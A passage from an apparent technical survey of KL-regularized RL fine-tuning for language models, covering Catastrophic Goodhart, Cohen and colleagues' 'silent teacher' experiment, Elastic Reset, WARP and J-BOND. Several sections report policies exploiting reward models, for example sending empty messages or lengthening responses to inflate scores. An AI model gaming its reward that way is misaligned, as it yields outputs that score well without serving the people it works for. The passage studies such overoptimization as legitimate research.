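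If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, almost all of the policy's responses can stay unchanged, so true quality barely changes while the measured reward rises sharply. But if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty enough raises true quality to any desired level.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also examines holding the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Under heavy-tailed errors, an optimizer that has reached the target can increase its reward only by making its exploits more extreme. This adds KL divergence, which the optimizer has to offset by reducing it elsewhere. Giving up ordinary quality will usually lower the reward less than exploiting less often. The argument is informal, but it suggests that a stable KL divergence would be poor evidence that a run is safe.

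#### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

The paper's measurements suggest that the extreme case did not occur in the reward models of the time. It tested two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, on random text, and also tested Starling on responses from Llama 2. Most of the reward distributions looked close to normal, although Starling's on random text was ambiguous. A search for adversarial text also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

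Light-tailed, independent errors should not have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, so it needs another explanation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* favours the view that the errors were not independent, because the features that made a proxy score a response too highly also made the response worse. The paper also allows that a better search might find heavy-tailed errors in the open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had them while the open ones did not. Whichever explanation is right, it argues that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason training on imperfect rewards has worked.

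Bounding the reward removes the heavy-tailed case. For example, a program that only marks answers right or wrong cannot give an extremely large reward. But bounding can be harmful, because a share-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### References that imitate people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a problem that bounded rewards don't solve. Developers might trust people not to do certain things, but the reference is only a model trained to predict people. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the reference model gives it a small probability because the data can't rule it out. A policy that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from the person.

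The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on shorter programs. For any explanation of how people behave, there is a slightly longer program that makes identical predictions until some event E that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts actions that maximize reward. Because the data cannot distinguish the two programs, the predictor must keep at least a share of 2^(−Δ) on the reward-seeking version, where Δ is the number of bits the addition takes.

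Once E happens, a policy can switch to acting on that version with a one-time KL divergence of about 0.69Δ nats, and further reward-seeking adds almost no more. This divergence is small whenever the event and the goal are simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how well the people in the data behaved.

More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The safe KL budget therefore grows very slowly too.

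#### The silent teacher

To test whether anything similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model, to play a teacher talking to a student. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. The reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. A constant KL penalty was hard to tune because it either prevented learning altogether or was outweighed by the reward once the policy found a high-reward strategy. They instead built a policy whose total KL could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

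The policies learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student usually replied with an empty message, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the pattern was established, the reference model also predicted empty messages, so continuing added little divergence. A limit of 20 nats also allowed the policy to switch from double to single spacing, which fit more empty turns into the transcript.

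With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can always produce an output to which the reference model assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would show a teacher repeatedly answering a student with silence. If they are right, the policy had moved further from human behaviour than from the model of human behaviour, as the theory predicts. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat policy 84.7 percent of the time, and to those of the 20-nat policy 88.7 percent of the time.

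Making the conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the KL divergence per token but didn't make silence less common. With a budget of 20 nats, silence became more common. The average per token can therefore be small in a long response even though the policy's behaviour has changed permanently, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward, so the experiment does not test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple. The theorem also assumes an ideal predictor that no one can build. The experiment does show that a modest budget can push a real base model into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce.

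A moving reference would not remove the problem, because once the reference has become more like the silent policy, further silence is penalized even less. Measuring distance differently doesn't help much either. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the changes in probability, would work worse than a KL limit even with a perfect model of the trusted person, because it makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that actions with zero probability under the reference keep zero probability under the policy.

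As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of several plausible explanations of how people behave. If the true explanation is among them, the KL divergence from this reference is never smaller than the divergence from people's actual behavior, so a limit on the first also limits the second. When the explanations disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. No one has a practical way to compute such a reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

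## 2023: Elastic Reset, which resets the policy and leaves the reference fixed

A fixed reference penalizes drift, and replacing the reference reduces the penalty on further drift. Neither returns the policy's weights to where they were. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) proposed periodically moving the policy back toward the starting model and then continuing training. If the run has a KL penalty, its reference stays fixed throughout.

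Elastic Reset undoes some of the policy's drift by resetting the policy, but later papers use "reset" for changes to the reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, and Ackermann and colleagues use "reference resets" to mean hard replacement, and the "hard reset" in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets both the reference and the optimizer's internal state. In all three cases the policy keeps its weights, so its existing drift remains and the penalty allows it to drift further.

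### Earlier resets

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studied how agents in control tasks can overfit to their first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. Periodically resetting the network helped across a wide range of tasks, even where standard regularization methods such as dropout did not. The agents recovered quickly because they could relearn from a replay buffer of past experience, and periodically emptying that buffer did severe damage.

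This recipe doesn't transfer directly to language models. Resetting to random weights would erase pretraining, and PPO-style training normally has no replay buffer.

Seeded iterated learning, from *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), came closer. Each round begins with a pretrained student model and an exact copy of it, the teacher. The teacher trains on the task reward and then labels a limited set of examples. The student, which still has the weights from the start of the round, learns to imitate those labels and becomes the starting point for the next round. The teacher's weights are discarded, so only what the student learns from the examples carries over from the teacher's training. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later found that models trained this way assigned lower probability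 to human text than models trained jointly on supervised data. Joint training tended to collapse late in the run, however, so they combined the two methods.

### How Elastic Reset works

Elastic Reset replaces the imitation step with a weight average. The policy's weights θ and their running average θ̄ both begin at the starting model, θ_0. After every update,

θ̄ ← η θ̄ + (1 − η) θ

and every n updates the method makes two copies, in this order:

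θ ← θ̄, then θ̄ ← θ_0

Elastic Reset uses the average only to reset the policy. The average is not used in the KL penalty, unlike the averaged references that appeared in 2024.

A reset doesn't change the objective. With a fixed reference and a fixed β, the optimal policy doesn't depend on where training starts, so training after each reset still moves the policy toward the same exponential tilt of the reference. If a reset returned the policy all the way to θ_0 and nothing else carried over, it would amount to starting a new, shorter run.

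A reset keeps whatever progress the average contains, and it also keeps the value function. PPO uses this network to judge individual tokens by predicting the final reward from a partly written response. Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that a poor value function early in training causes drift that doesn't increase reward, and that after a reset the policy can retrain with a better one. To test the first claim, they compared standard PPO with a version that used a frozen reward model in place of the learned value function. Both reached the same reward, but the frozen version drifted more. This supports the claim that a poor value function causes drift, but it doesn't test resets.

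The second copy, θ̄ ← θ_0, can limit drift over many rounds. Suppose the policy moves away from θ_0 in a straight line at constant speed, covering a distance of 1 between resets, and the average's memory, 1/(1 − η), equals the reset interval. At the first reset the average has covered 0.37, so the policy goes back from 1 to 0.37. Because the average then restarts from θ_0, the next two resets put the policy at 0.60 and 0.75, and later resets put it closer and closer to 1. The policy therefore never gets further than 2 from θ_0. Without the second copy, each reset would leave the policy 0.37 further out than the last, without limit.

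This only works if the memory is long enough. When the memory is much shorter than the interval between resets, θ_0's weight in the average decays to near zero well before the interval ends, and the second copy makes almost no difference.

### The translation game

The first experiment used two small translation models, French to English and English to German, both pretrained on transcribed talks. The pair was then trained to translate French image captions into German through English, without using the English captions. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, updated the French-to-English model using a reward based on how well the second model could recover the German. This reward does not require good English, so the intermediate text can drift into a code that only the two models share.

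Noukhovitch and colleagues scored both outputs with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The German score measures performance on the task, and the English score measures how much of the original ability is left. They ran each method for 50,000 updates with five random seeds, and for Elastic Reset they reset the policy every 23,000 updates.

| Method | German (task) | English (retained ability) |
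|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| French-to-English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| REINFORCE alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| + KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| + supervised pretraining task | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| + seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| + resets to the starting model | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| + resets to the average only | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| + Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset scored 0.3 points lower than the KL penalty on the task but 5.5 points higher on English. The KL penalty in this comparison used a small language model of English text as its reference, rather than the usual choice of the starting translation model, so it could penalize unnatural English but not a fluent mistranslation. When the game was repeated with an LSTM, an older type of network, the gap in English shrank to 1.1 points (32.6 against 31.5), and the task scores were nearly equal.

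The timing of the final evaluation also favours Elastic Reset. Its second reset came at update 46,000, so its policy was scored only 4,000 updates after a reset, while the other policies had been drifting for 50,000.

In the last three rows, resetting to the average alone did as well as the full method, and both retained more English than resetting to the starting model. The stated settings would explain the first result. With η = 0.99, the starting model's share of the average falls to roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁰ over 23,000 updates. If the code followed those settings literally, each reset replaced the policy with an average of its own recent weights, and the second copy had no effect. The benefit in this experiment may then have come mostly from smoothing out noise in the weights, rather than from moving back toward the starting model.

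Seeded iterated learning did worse than plain REINFORCE here, although its inventors had reported that it fully preserved English while greatly improving the German. Noukhovitch and colleagues worked with the inventors for months but could not reproduce that result. They suspect the cause is a difference in the pretrained models.

### Comparing frontiers instead of final scores

The table also shows why final scores can fail to rank methods. The KL penalty beats the supervised pretraining task on German and loses to it on English, so neither is better overall. Noukhovitch and colleagues add that the length of a run is arbitrary, because these models never settle at a final reward and developers stop training before the drift becomes catastrophic. A method that looks worse at update 50,000 might therefore have looked better at 30,000.

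"Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset" compares whole reward–drift frontiers, which plot the least drift each method achieved at each task score, so the comparison doesn't depend on when training stops. In the translation game, Elastic Reset drifted less than the other methods at every task score it reached.

This removes the problem with when the last reset happens, but it can introduce a smaller bias. An uninterrupted run usually passes through each reward level once, while a policy that resets twice can pass through the same level up to three times, and the plot shows only the best pass. When measurements are noisy, more passes produce a lower minimum even if the typical checkpoint is no better.

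### Movie reviews and the ablations

The second experiment trained the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue IMDB movie reviews as positively as possible. A small classifier scored sentiment from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. The experiment measured drift by perplexity on real reviews, which rises as the model assigns less probability to human-written text. Perplexity can therefore detect when a policy has stopped producing things people write, a

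 change that the usual KL divergence barely penalizes.

| Method | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.45 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.596 ± 0.02 | 33.45 ± 0.40 |
| NLPO | 0.558 ± 0.06 | 33.12 ± 0.74 |
| Elastic Reset | 0.611 ± 0.02 | 33.32 ± 0.23 |

Over five seeds, the final scores of PPO and Elastic Reset differ by less than the error margins. The difference is clearer on the frontiers, where Elastic Reset is ahead at every reward.

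NLPO, a 2022 variant of PPO, restrains the policy with a delayed copy of itself, called the masking model. The masking model starts as the pretrained model, and training periodically overwrites it with the current policy. At each token, the policy may choose only from the masking model's top-p tokens, the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. The mask therefore forbids unusual tokens that a KL penalty would only discourage. But because the masking model is updated to match the policy, it limits movement from a recent copy rather than total drift, much as hard replacement does. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that NLPO performed about like PPO or slightly worse. They could not reproduce the stronger scores in the original NLPO paper, and one of its authors agreed that they should report the reproduced scores.

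PPO used β = 0.1 and Elastic Reset used β = 0.001, so the main comparison changes the penalty as well as adding resets. A sweep over β partly addresses this confound. Larger β gave PPO better frontiers but slower training. Elastic Reset's results changed little between β = 0.0001 and 0.01, and with no penalty it roughly matched the best PPO frontier. Resets could therefore replace the penalty on this task, though resets with a small penalty worked best.

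The other ablations varied the resets themselves:

- Resetting only to the average worked better at low rewards, and resetting to the starting model worked better at high rewards, where the average had drifted too far. The full method beat both.
- Values of η from 0.95 to 0.999 gave similar frontiers.
- Resetting every 10, 17, 26 or 35 epochs also made little difference to the frontier, although the paper found no further improvement after two resets.

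Unlike in the translation game, the second copy mattered. The average also seems to have moved far more slowly than η = 0.995 per update would imply. In a separate 100-epoch run without resets, the policy came close to the maximum reward while its average improved only slightly. That average still had a better trade-off between reward and perplexity than the policy, so averaging alone gives part of the gain, but only after much longer training.

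### A 7-billion-parameter assistant

The largest experiment trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The reward model predicted which of two answers users had upvoted more, and was right 64 percent of the time. Training changed only LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters, so Elastic Reset averaged and reset only those. Both methods used β = 0.02, so this is the cleanest comparison of the three. The runs lasted 600 epochs, with resets at epochs 260 and 520.

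| Measure | Before training | PPO | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain | 0 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Perplexity | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval pass@10 | 12.7% | 10.7% | 13.0% |

HumanEval has 164 programming problems, and pass@1 is the share that a model solves on its first attempt. PPO lost nearly a third of the model's original score, while Elastic Reset lost none. This is the paper's best evidence that resets preserve a useful ability, because HumanEval tests whether code works and had no role in the reward. But the gap is about five problems, and the error margins in the table show variation between reward models, not between training runs.

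On the frontier, measured here with KL divergence from the starting model, Elastic Reset was equal to PPO or slightly worse at low rewards and clearly better at high ones. The policy's drift fell slightly at the first reset and much more at the second. Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the reset times based on signs of overfitting, and say the method is sensitive to that choice, although the IMDB results varied little with it.

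The reward gain is harder to interpret. The reported reward is the average score from the reward model used in training and two others that differ only in their random seed. Models trained on the same upvotes can share mistakes, so they are a weak substitute for an independent gold reward, which the paper acknowledges it lacked. Gao and colleagues had found that stronger KL penalties improved the frontier for the optimized reward but not for the gold reward. Elastic Reset's better frontiers on IMDB and StackExchange could likewise fail to hold under a gold reward. This is less of a concern for the translation game, because its task score compares the output with human translations.

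### Policy resets in 2025

Later papers test other kinds of policy reset, but none tests Elastic Reset in its original form. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) supply the missing gold reward, using a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model each time. Each round started from the supervised model, the latest policy, or a point between the previous round's initial and final weights.

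Restarting from the supervised model was the most robust method. Policies that continued training without a reset could not recover once they over-optimized, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Interpolation improved steadily, especially with a larger reward model, but did not match restarting. Wolf and colleagues caution that restarting limits how much a policy can gain from continued optimization.

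The interpolated runs also moved the reference to each round's new initial policy. This probably mattered little, because β was only 0.0001, so even 200 nats of divergence lowered the reward by 0.02 units. Retraining the reward model matters more, because each restarted policy is trained against a better reward model, whereas Elastic Reset trains the reset policy against the same one, which still has the same flaws.

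*RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) revives something close to seeded iterated learning for mathematical reasoning. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, it discards the trained weights, returns to the policy that began the round, and fine-tunes that policy on correct answers collected along the way, keeping only those to problems solved less than 10 percent of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, three such rounds gave an average accuracy of 34.4 percent on four benchmarks, compared with 31.5 percent after 600 uninterrupted steps. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 55.7 percent, compared with 48.3 percent.

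After uninterrupted training, that second measure was below the base model's on three of the four benchmarks. RLoop raised it above the base model's on all four. Within each round, the model trained with RLoop forgot previously solved problems about as fast as under ordinary training, but it forgot much less from one round to the next. RLoop avoided the exploding gradients that destroyed the ordinary run at around 750 steps. However, RLoop adds both a reset and supervised training on hard problems, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

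*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) better isolates the effect of the reset. Its method, LoRR, trains on preference pairs and uses each batch three times. Before each pass, it sets the weights of the attention layers' output projections halfway between their current and initial values. With Llama 3.2 3B, removing the reset lowered accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test from 43.0 to 41.7 percent, and on the harder MATH test from 37.9 to 36.1 percent. Resetting every layer lowered GSM8K accuracy further, to 37.8 percent, almost exactly the untrained model's score. Elastic Reset might therefore have worked better if it had reset only some of its trainable weights instead of all of them.

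Liu and colleagues also compared LoRR with raising the KL penalty. Across six mathematics benchmarks, LoRR averaged 28.4 percent on Llama against 27.5 for the best penalty, and 39.9 on Qwen2.5 3B against 39.6. These margins are small, and they can't be attributed to the reset alone, because LoRR also mixes in supervised training and replaces its reference after each pass. Liu and colleagues did not test LoRR with PPO or other on-policy methods, for which Noukhovitch and colleagues designed Elastic Reset.

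## 2024: Weight-averaged references in training from human feedback

Elastic Reset kept a running average of the policy's weights but used it only to reset the policy. *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies), by Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), uses such an average as the reference in the KL penalty, so the reference trails the policy. WARP also uses weight averaging to merge policies from separate runs and to move the merged policy part of the way back to where those runs began. Good results for WARP as a whole therefore don't show that an averaged reference beats a fixed one.

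### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Moving a trained policy back toward its starting weights had already worked well on its own. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained a policy as usual and then interpolated between its weights θ and the weights θ_0 from before training:

θ_α = (1 − α) θ_0 + α θ

Their main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on example conversations and then trained it to be helpful and harmless by rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to each prompt and is trained on the one a reward model scores highest. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on commonsense questions rose at first and then fell.

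Lin and colleagues compared interpolation with early stopping, penalties on the change in weights, low-rank training, distillation from the starting model, and a moving-average method that they credit to Noukhovitch and colleagues. All of these reduced forgetting but lost some reward. Interpolation had the best trade-off almost everywhere, and they report a similar result when comparing it with PPO with a KL penalty.

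They also tried mixing pretraining text into the run, using four times as much of it as reinforcement learning data. This did better than interpolation on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense questions and translation. Even 400 million tokens of replayed text are only about 0.03 percent of the 1.2 trillion tokens the model was pretrained on, so some abilities may hardly appear in the sample.

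The effect of interpolation depends on the layer. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first third of the network, both the reward and the scores on older tasks improved. They argue that early layers hold features, such as word representations, that serve both kinds of task, and that averaging makes these features more varied. They then gave each third of the network its own α while keeping the mean fixed. With a mean of 0.2, this raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model, from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, as judged by GPT-4. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

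These gains are small, but by the paper's formula, α = 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change that training made to the weights. Much of that change had apparently not been improving the answers.

### The four steps of WARP

WARP begins with M separate reinforcement learning runs from the same initial weights θ_init, which are the supervised model's weights in the first round. The runs differ only in prompt order. Each run has its own averaged reference, which moves toward the policy at rate μ after every training step.

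The second step merges the trained policies. Let δ_1 and δ_2 be the changes in weights that two runs made, and let Ω be the angle between them. Spherical interpolation gives

θ_merged = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] δ_1 + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] δ_2

where λ sets the balance between the runs. Ramé and colleagues apply the formula to each layer separately, with λ = 1/2.

The formula matters because the two changes are almost perpendicular. At Ω = 90°, it multiplies each change by 0.71, so two changes of equal length merge into one of the same length. An ordinary average multiplies each by 0.5, which shortens the merged change to 71 percent of that length and pulls the policy back toward θ_init. If reward responded linearly to the weights, an ordinary average would increase reward by the mean of the two runs' gains, and spherical interpolation would increase it by 1.41 times that mean. The measurements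 are consistent with this prediction. Spherical interpolation raised the reward above that of either run and slightly increased the KL divergence, whereas ordinary averaging mainly lowered the divergence.

Ramé and colleagues suspect that the changes are perpendicular because each policy trains on its own responses. In earlier work on supervised fine-tuning, where every run imitates the same answers, the angles were between 40° and 80°.

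In the third step, WARP interpolates back toward the initial weights, much as Lin and colleagues did:

θ_η = (1 − η) θ_init + η θ_merged

This is a partial policy reset. Varying η from 1 to 0 traces a curve from high reward and high drift down to the initial model, with higher reward at a given drift than the training runs achieved. Ramé and colleagues explain the curve's shape by two bounds: the KL divergence at η is at most η times its value at η = 1, and the reward gain is at least η times the full gain. They derived the KL bound by treating the interpolated weights as a mixture of the two models' probabilities, and they observed the reward bound.

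The derivation is fragile because interpolating weights may act more like averaging log-probabilities, in which case the bound can fail. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the initial model gives one of them a probability of 0.01 while the trained policy gives it 0.9999. Averaging their log-odds gives a probability of about 0.91 and a KL divergence from the initial model of 3.9 nats, well over half of the trained policy's 4.6. In the runs, the divergence was convex in η but almost linear, so the curve's advantage seems to come mostly from the reward, which falls slowly as the policy moves back toward the initial model.

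The last step repeats the procedure with the policy at η = 0.3 as the new θ_init. Each repetition moves both the starting point of the runs and the initial reference. The supervised model is not used after the first round, so nothing limits total drift the way Elastic Reset's second copy can. Ramé and colleagues also tested interpolating back to the supervised model instead of to each round's initial weights, and the resulting frontiers were similar.

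### Why an averaged reference loosens the constraint

Because an averaged reference follows the policy, the same β permits more and more drift from the starting model. The tilt argument from the first section gives a rough idea of how much. If every update solved its objective exactly, the policy after t updates would match the optimum for a fixed reference at strength

β_t = β / (1 + μt)

Ramé and colleagues used β = 0.1 and trained for 9,000 steps. With μ = 0.01, the equivalent strength falls to 0.05 after 100 updates, 0.01 after 900 and about 0.001 by the end of training, though real updates should loosen the constraint more slowly. They describe this as automatic annealing, in which the policy starts strongly tied to the supervised model and the constraint gradually weakens.

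After 9,000 updates, the supervised model's share of the average is about 10⁻³⁹. So for most of the run, the penalty only keeps the policy close to recent versions of itself, and any protection for older abilities has to come from the later interpolation toward θ_init.

Ramé and colleagues expect a second benefit. An average of recent weights often performs better than the latest weights, so a penalty that pulls the policy toward the average should also improve it by pulling it toward a slightly better model. As evidence, they averaged the weights of their fixed-reference runs, without feeding the average back into training. The averaged models matched or beat the policies they came from on the reward–drift frontier.

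### The comparison on Gemma 7B

Ramé and colleagues tested the averaged reference by training Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, on conversational prompts with a variant of REINFORCE. For comparison, they ran training with the supervised model as the reference throughout and varied β. The rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

With a fixed reference, the reward levelled off near −0.62 at β = 0.1 and near −0.46 at β = 0.01. With no penalty, it rose very fast, but the run was stopped after about 1,000 steps, when the KL divergence from the supervised model had reached 200. The run with an averaged reference and β = 0.1 reached higher rewards than the two penalized runs with a fixed reference, and it had the best reward-KL frontier overall.

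At low drift, however, the fixed reference with β = 0.01 could match the averaged one, as the ideal case predicts, since both methods should pass through the same policies. The averaged reference did better at levels of drift where the fixed one had already stopped improving. Part of its practical advantage is that one run covers a wide range of the frontier without anyone having to choose the right β beforehand.

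The paper gives the averaging rate μ as 0.1 in its description of this experiment, which would mean a memory of 10 updates, but as 0.01 in the method description and general settings, a memory of 100. The appendix states that every run with an averaged reference used 0.01 unless the experiment varied it, so 0.1 is probably a misprint.

That appendix experiment also tests the formula for β_t. Late in a run, β_t is close to β/(μt), so halving μ should have the same effect as doubling β. Ramé and colleagues tried each change, with μ = 0.005 and β = 0.2, and found that they behaved alike. Both slowed training, as the formula predicts, but they also slightly improved the frontier, which it does not. A slower reference therefore seems slightly more efficient per unit of drift, but it takes more steps.

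#### What the reward scores leave open

The reward in all these curves comes from the same reward model that the runs were optimizing. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model they had, so they had no larger one to check the results independently, and they warn that its scores are reliable only near the supervised model. The averaged reference's advantage appears further from the supervised model, so its better frontier, like that of Elastic Reset, might not hold under a gold reward.

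There is direct evidence that policies exploited the reward model in at least one way. Responses grew longer as drift increased, and reward models tend to favour longer responses. At the same KL divergence, policies from WARP's third round wrote longer responses than those from the first, so some of the improvement between rounds may come from length. Subtracting 0.0005 per unit of length from the reward made responses much shorter. Merging a policy trained this way with one trained without the deduction also improved the frontier, perhaps because the two policies differed more than usual.

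Responses to the same prompt also became more alike as drift increased. A method that reaches higher drift can therefore lose variety even when its frontier is better.

Later experiments by Wolf and colleagues did use a gold reward. They support WARP's third step in a smaller model but don't test the averaged reference.

### What merging adds

Comparisons with other models show more clearly which parts of WARP mattered. Ramé and colleagues scored each pair of answers to held-out prompts from −1.5 to 1.5, with positive scores favouring the Gemma policy.

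| Policy | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Averaged reference alone | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The averaged reference alone did about as well as Gemma 1.1. Ramé and colleagues improved on that release only after they added merging and interpolation, and the improvement stopped after round three.

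The tie with Gemma 1.1 does not show whether the averaged reference helped. *BOND* (2024) reports that Gemma 1.1 was also trained with an averaged reference, as part of the J-BOND algorithm, and no row in the table isolates a fixed reference.

The later rows also used more computation. Round one combines two runs of 9,000 steps, and the total reaches 46,000 by the end of round three, about five times that of a single run. Two tests suggest that the extra steps alone don't explain the gain. Interpolating a single policy back toward its starting model improved the reward much less than merging two policies first. Averaging four late checkpoints from one run before interpolating did not help, so the merged policies apparently need to come from independent runs. Merging more policies, up to five, kept improving the frontier.

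On standard benchmarks, Ramé and colleagues compared the policy from round three with Gemma 1.1:

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Big-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

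WARP scored higher on all six, with the largest gain in school mathematics. However, the comparison tests the whole procedure at once, and its baseline, J-BOND, was also trained from human feedback. Without the supervised model's scores, which the table omits, we can't tell whether WARP preserved more abilities than J-BOND did or taught the model something new. The gains also may not carry over to other kinds of training, since WARP did poorly on search tasks in a 2026 comparison.

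### J-BOND: averaging compared with replacement

J-BOND provides the most direct comparison between an averaged reference and hard replacement. It grew out of an attempt to train a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling, so that one response would be as good as the best of N. Let p(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. The best-of-N distribution is then approximately

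π_N(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p(y)^(N−1)

This is an exponential tilt with log p(y) as the reward and 1/(N − 1) as the penalty strength. Only the ranking of responses matters, so an enormous score from a faulty reward model has no more influence than any other top score.

Best-of-N sampling takes a lot of compute when N is large, and N has to be chosen in advance. *BOND* avoids both problems by updating the reference during training. Taking the best of two samples from a best-of-two distribution is the same as taking the best of four from the original, so after M rounds the policy imitates best-of-2^M. On a news summarization task, the reward kept rising when the reference was replaced every 1,000 steps, whereas runs with a fixed reference and N of 4, 8 or 16 levelled off. But both kinds of run followed essentially the same curve of reward against KL divergence from the original model. Hard replacement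 moved the policy further along this curve without raising the reward at a given KL divergence, as the ideal case predicts.

J-BOND then updates the reference by averaging weights instead of replacing it outright. At each step, the policy writes one response to a prompt and the averaged reference writes two. The policy trains to imitate the better of the reference's two responses. It also receives a reward of −log 16 if its own response scores below both of them, and 0 otherwise, together with a KL penalty toward the reference. The value −log 16 is calibrated so that a response of median quality, which scores below both samples a quarter of the time, has an expected reward of −log 2, equal to its log p(y).

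On Gemma 7B, one run updated the reference as a moving average of the policy's weights with μ = 0.02, and the other copied the policy into the reference every 50 steps. These settings are comparable because an averaging rate of 0.02 effectively averages over 50 updates. The reward rose at the same pace in both runs, but the KL divergence from the supervised model was significantly lower with the moving average.

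If both runs had followed the ideal curve, equal rewards would have meant equal drift. The difference must therefore come from imperfect optimization, and noise is a plausible cause. A copied reference keeps the random error in the weights at that step, and the penalty then holds the policy near that reference for the next 50 steps. Averaging the weights removes much of that error. *BOND* also attributes lower variance and more stable training to the average.

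This is good but limited evidence that averaging the reference works better than replacing it frequently. It comes from one model and one replacement interval, and the score is again the reward that the runs optimized. The reference in J-BOND also supplies the two competing responses, so averaging changes the training signal as well as the penalty. The result may not fully transfer to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reference affects only the penalty.

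In the other experiments, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.1 made the reward rise faster on Gemma 2B. At μ = 0.05, adding a further KL penalty toward the averaged reference slowed the policy's drift and improved the frontier. As in WARP, a tighter constraint was slower but more efficient.

*BOND* also compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B against REINFORCE with a fixed reference, at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. J-BOND had a better frontier than REINFORCE at all four settings, and its KL divergence grew at a roughly constant rate. Some of these β values are as weak as those an averaged reference would reach late in a run, so an overly strong fixed penalty does not fully explain the gap. But J-BOND also uses a different loss and replaces raw scores with comparisons, and either change could have helped.

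By 2024, Google had used J-BOND, with its averaged reference, for several released models. *BOND* lists the 2B and 7B versions of Gemma 1.1, the 2B and 9B versions of RecurrentGemma, and CodeGemma 1.1.

### Nash-MD: mixing probabilities instead of weights

A reference can also combine two models' probabilities without averaging their weights. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) did this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, where they replaced the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a person prefers one response to another. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over any other policy's.

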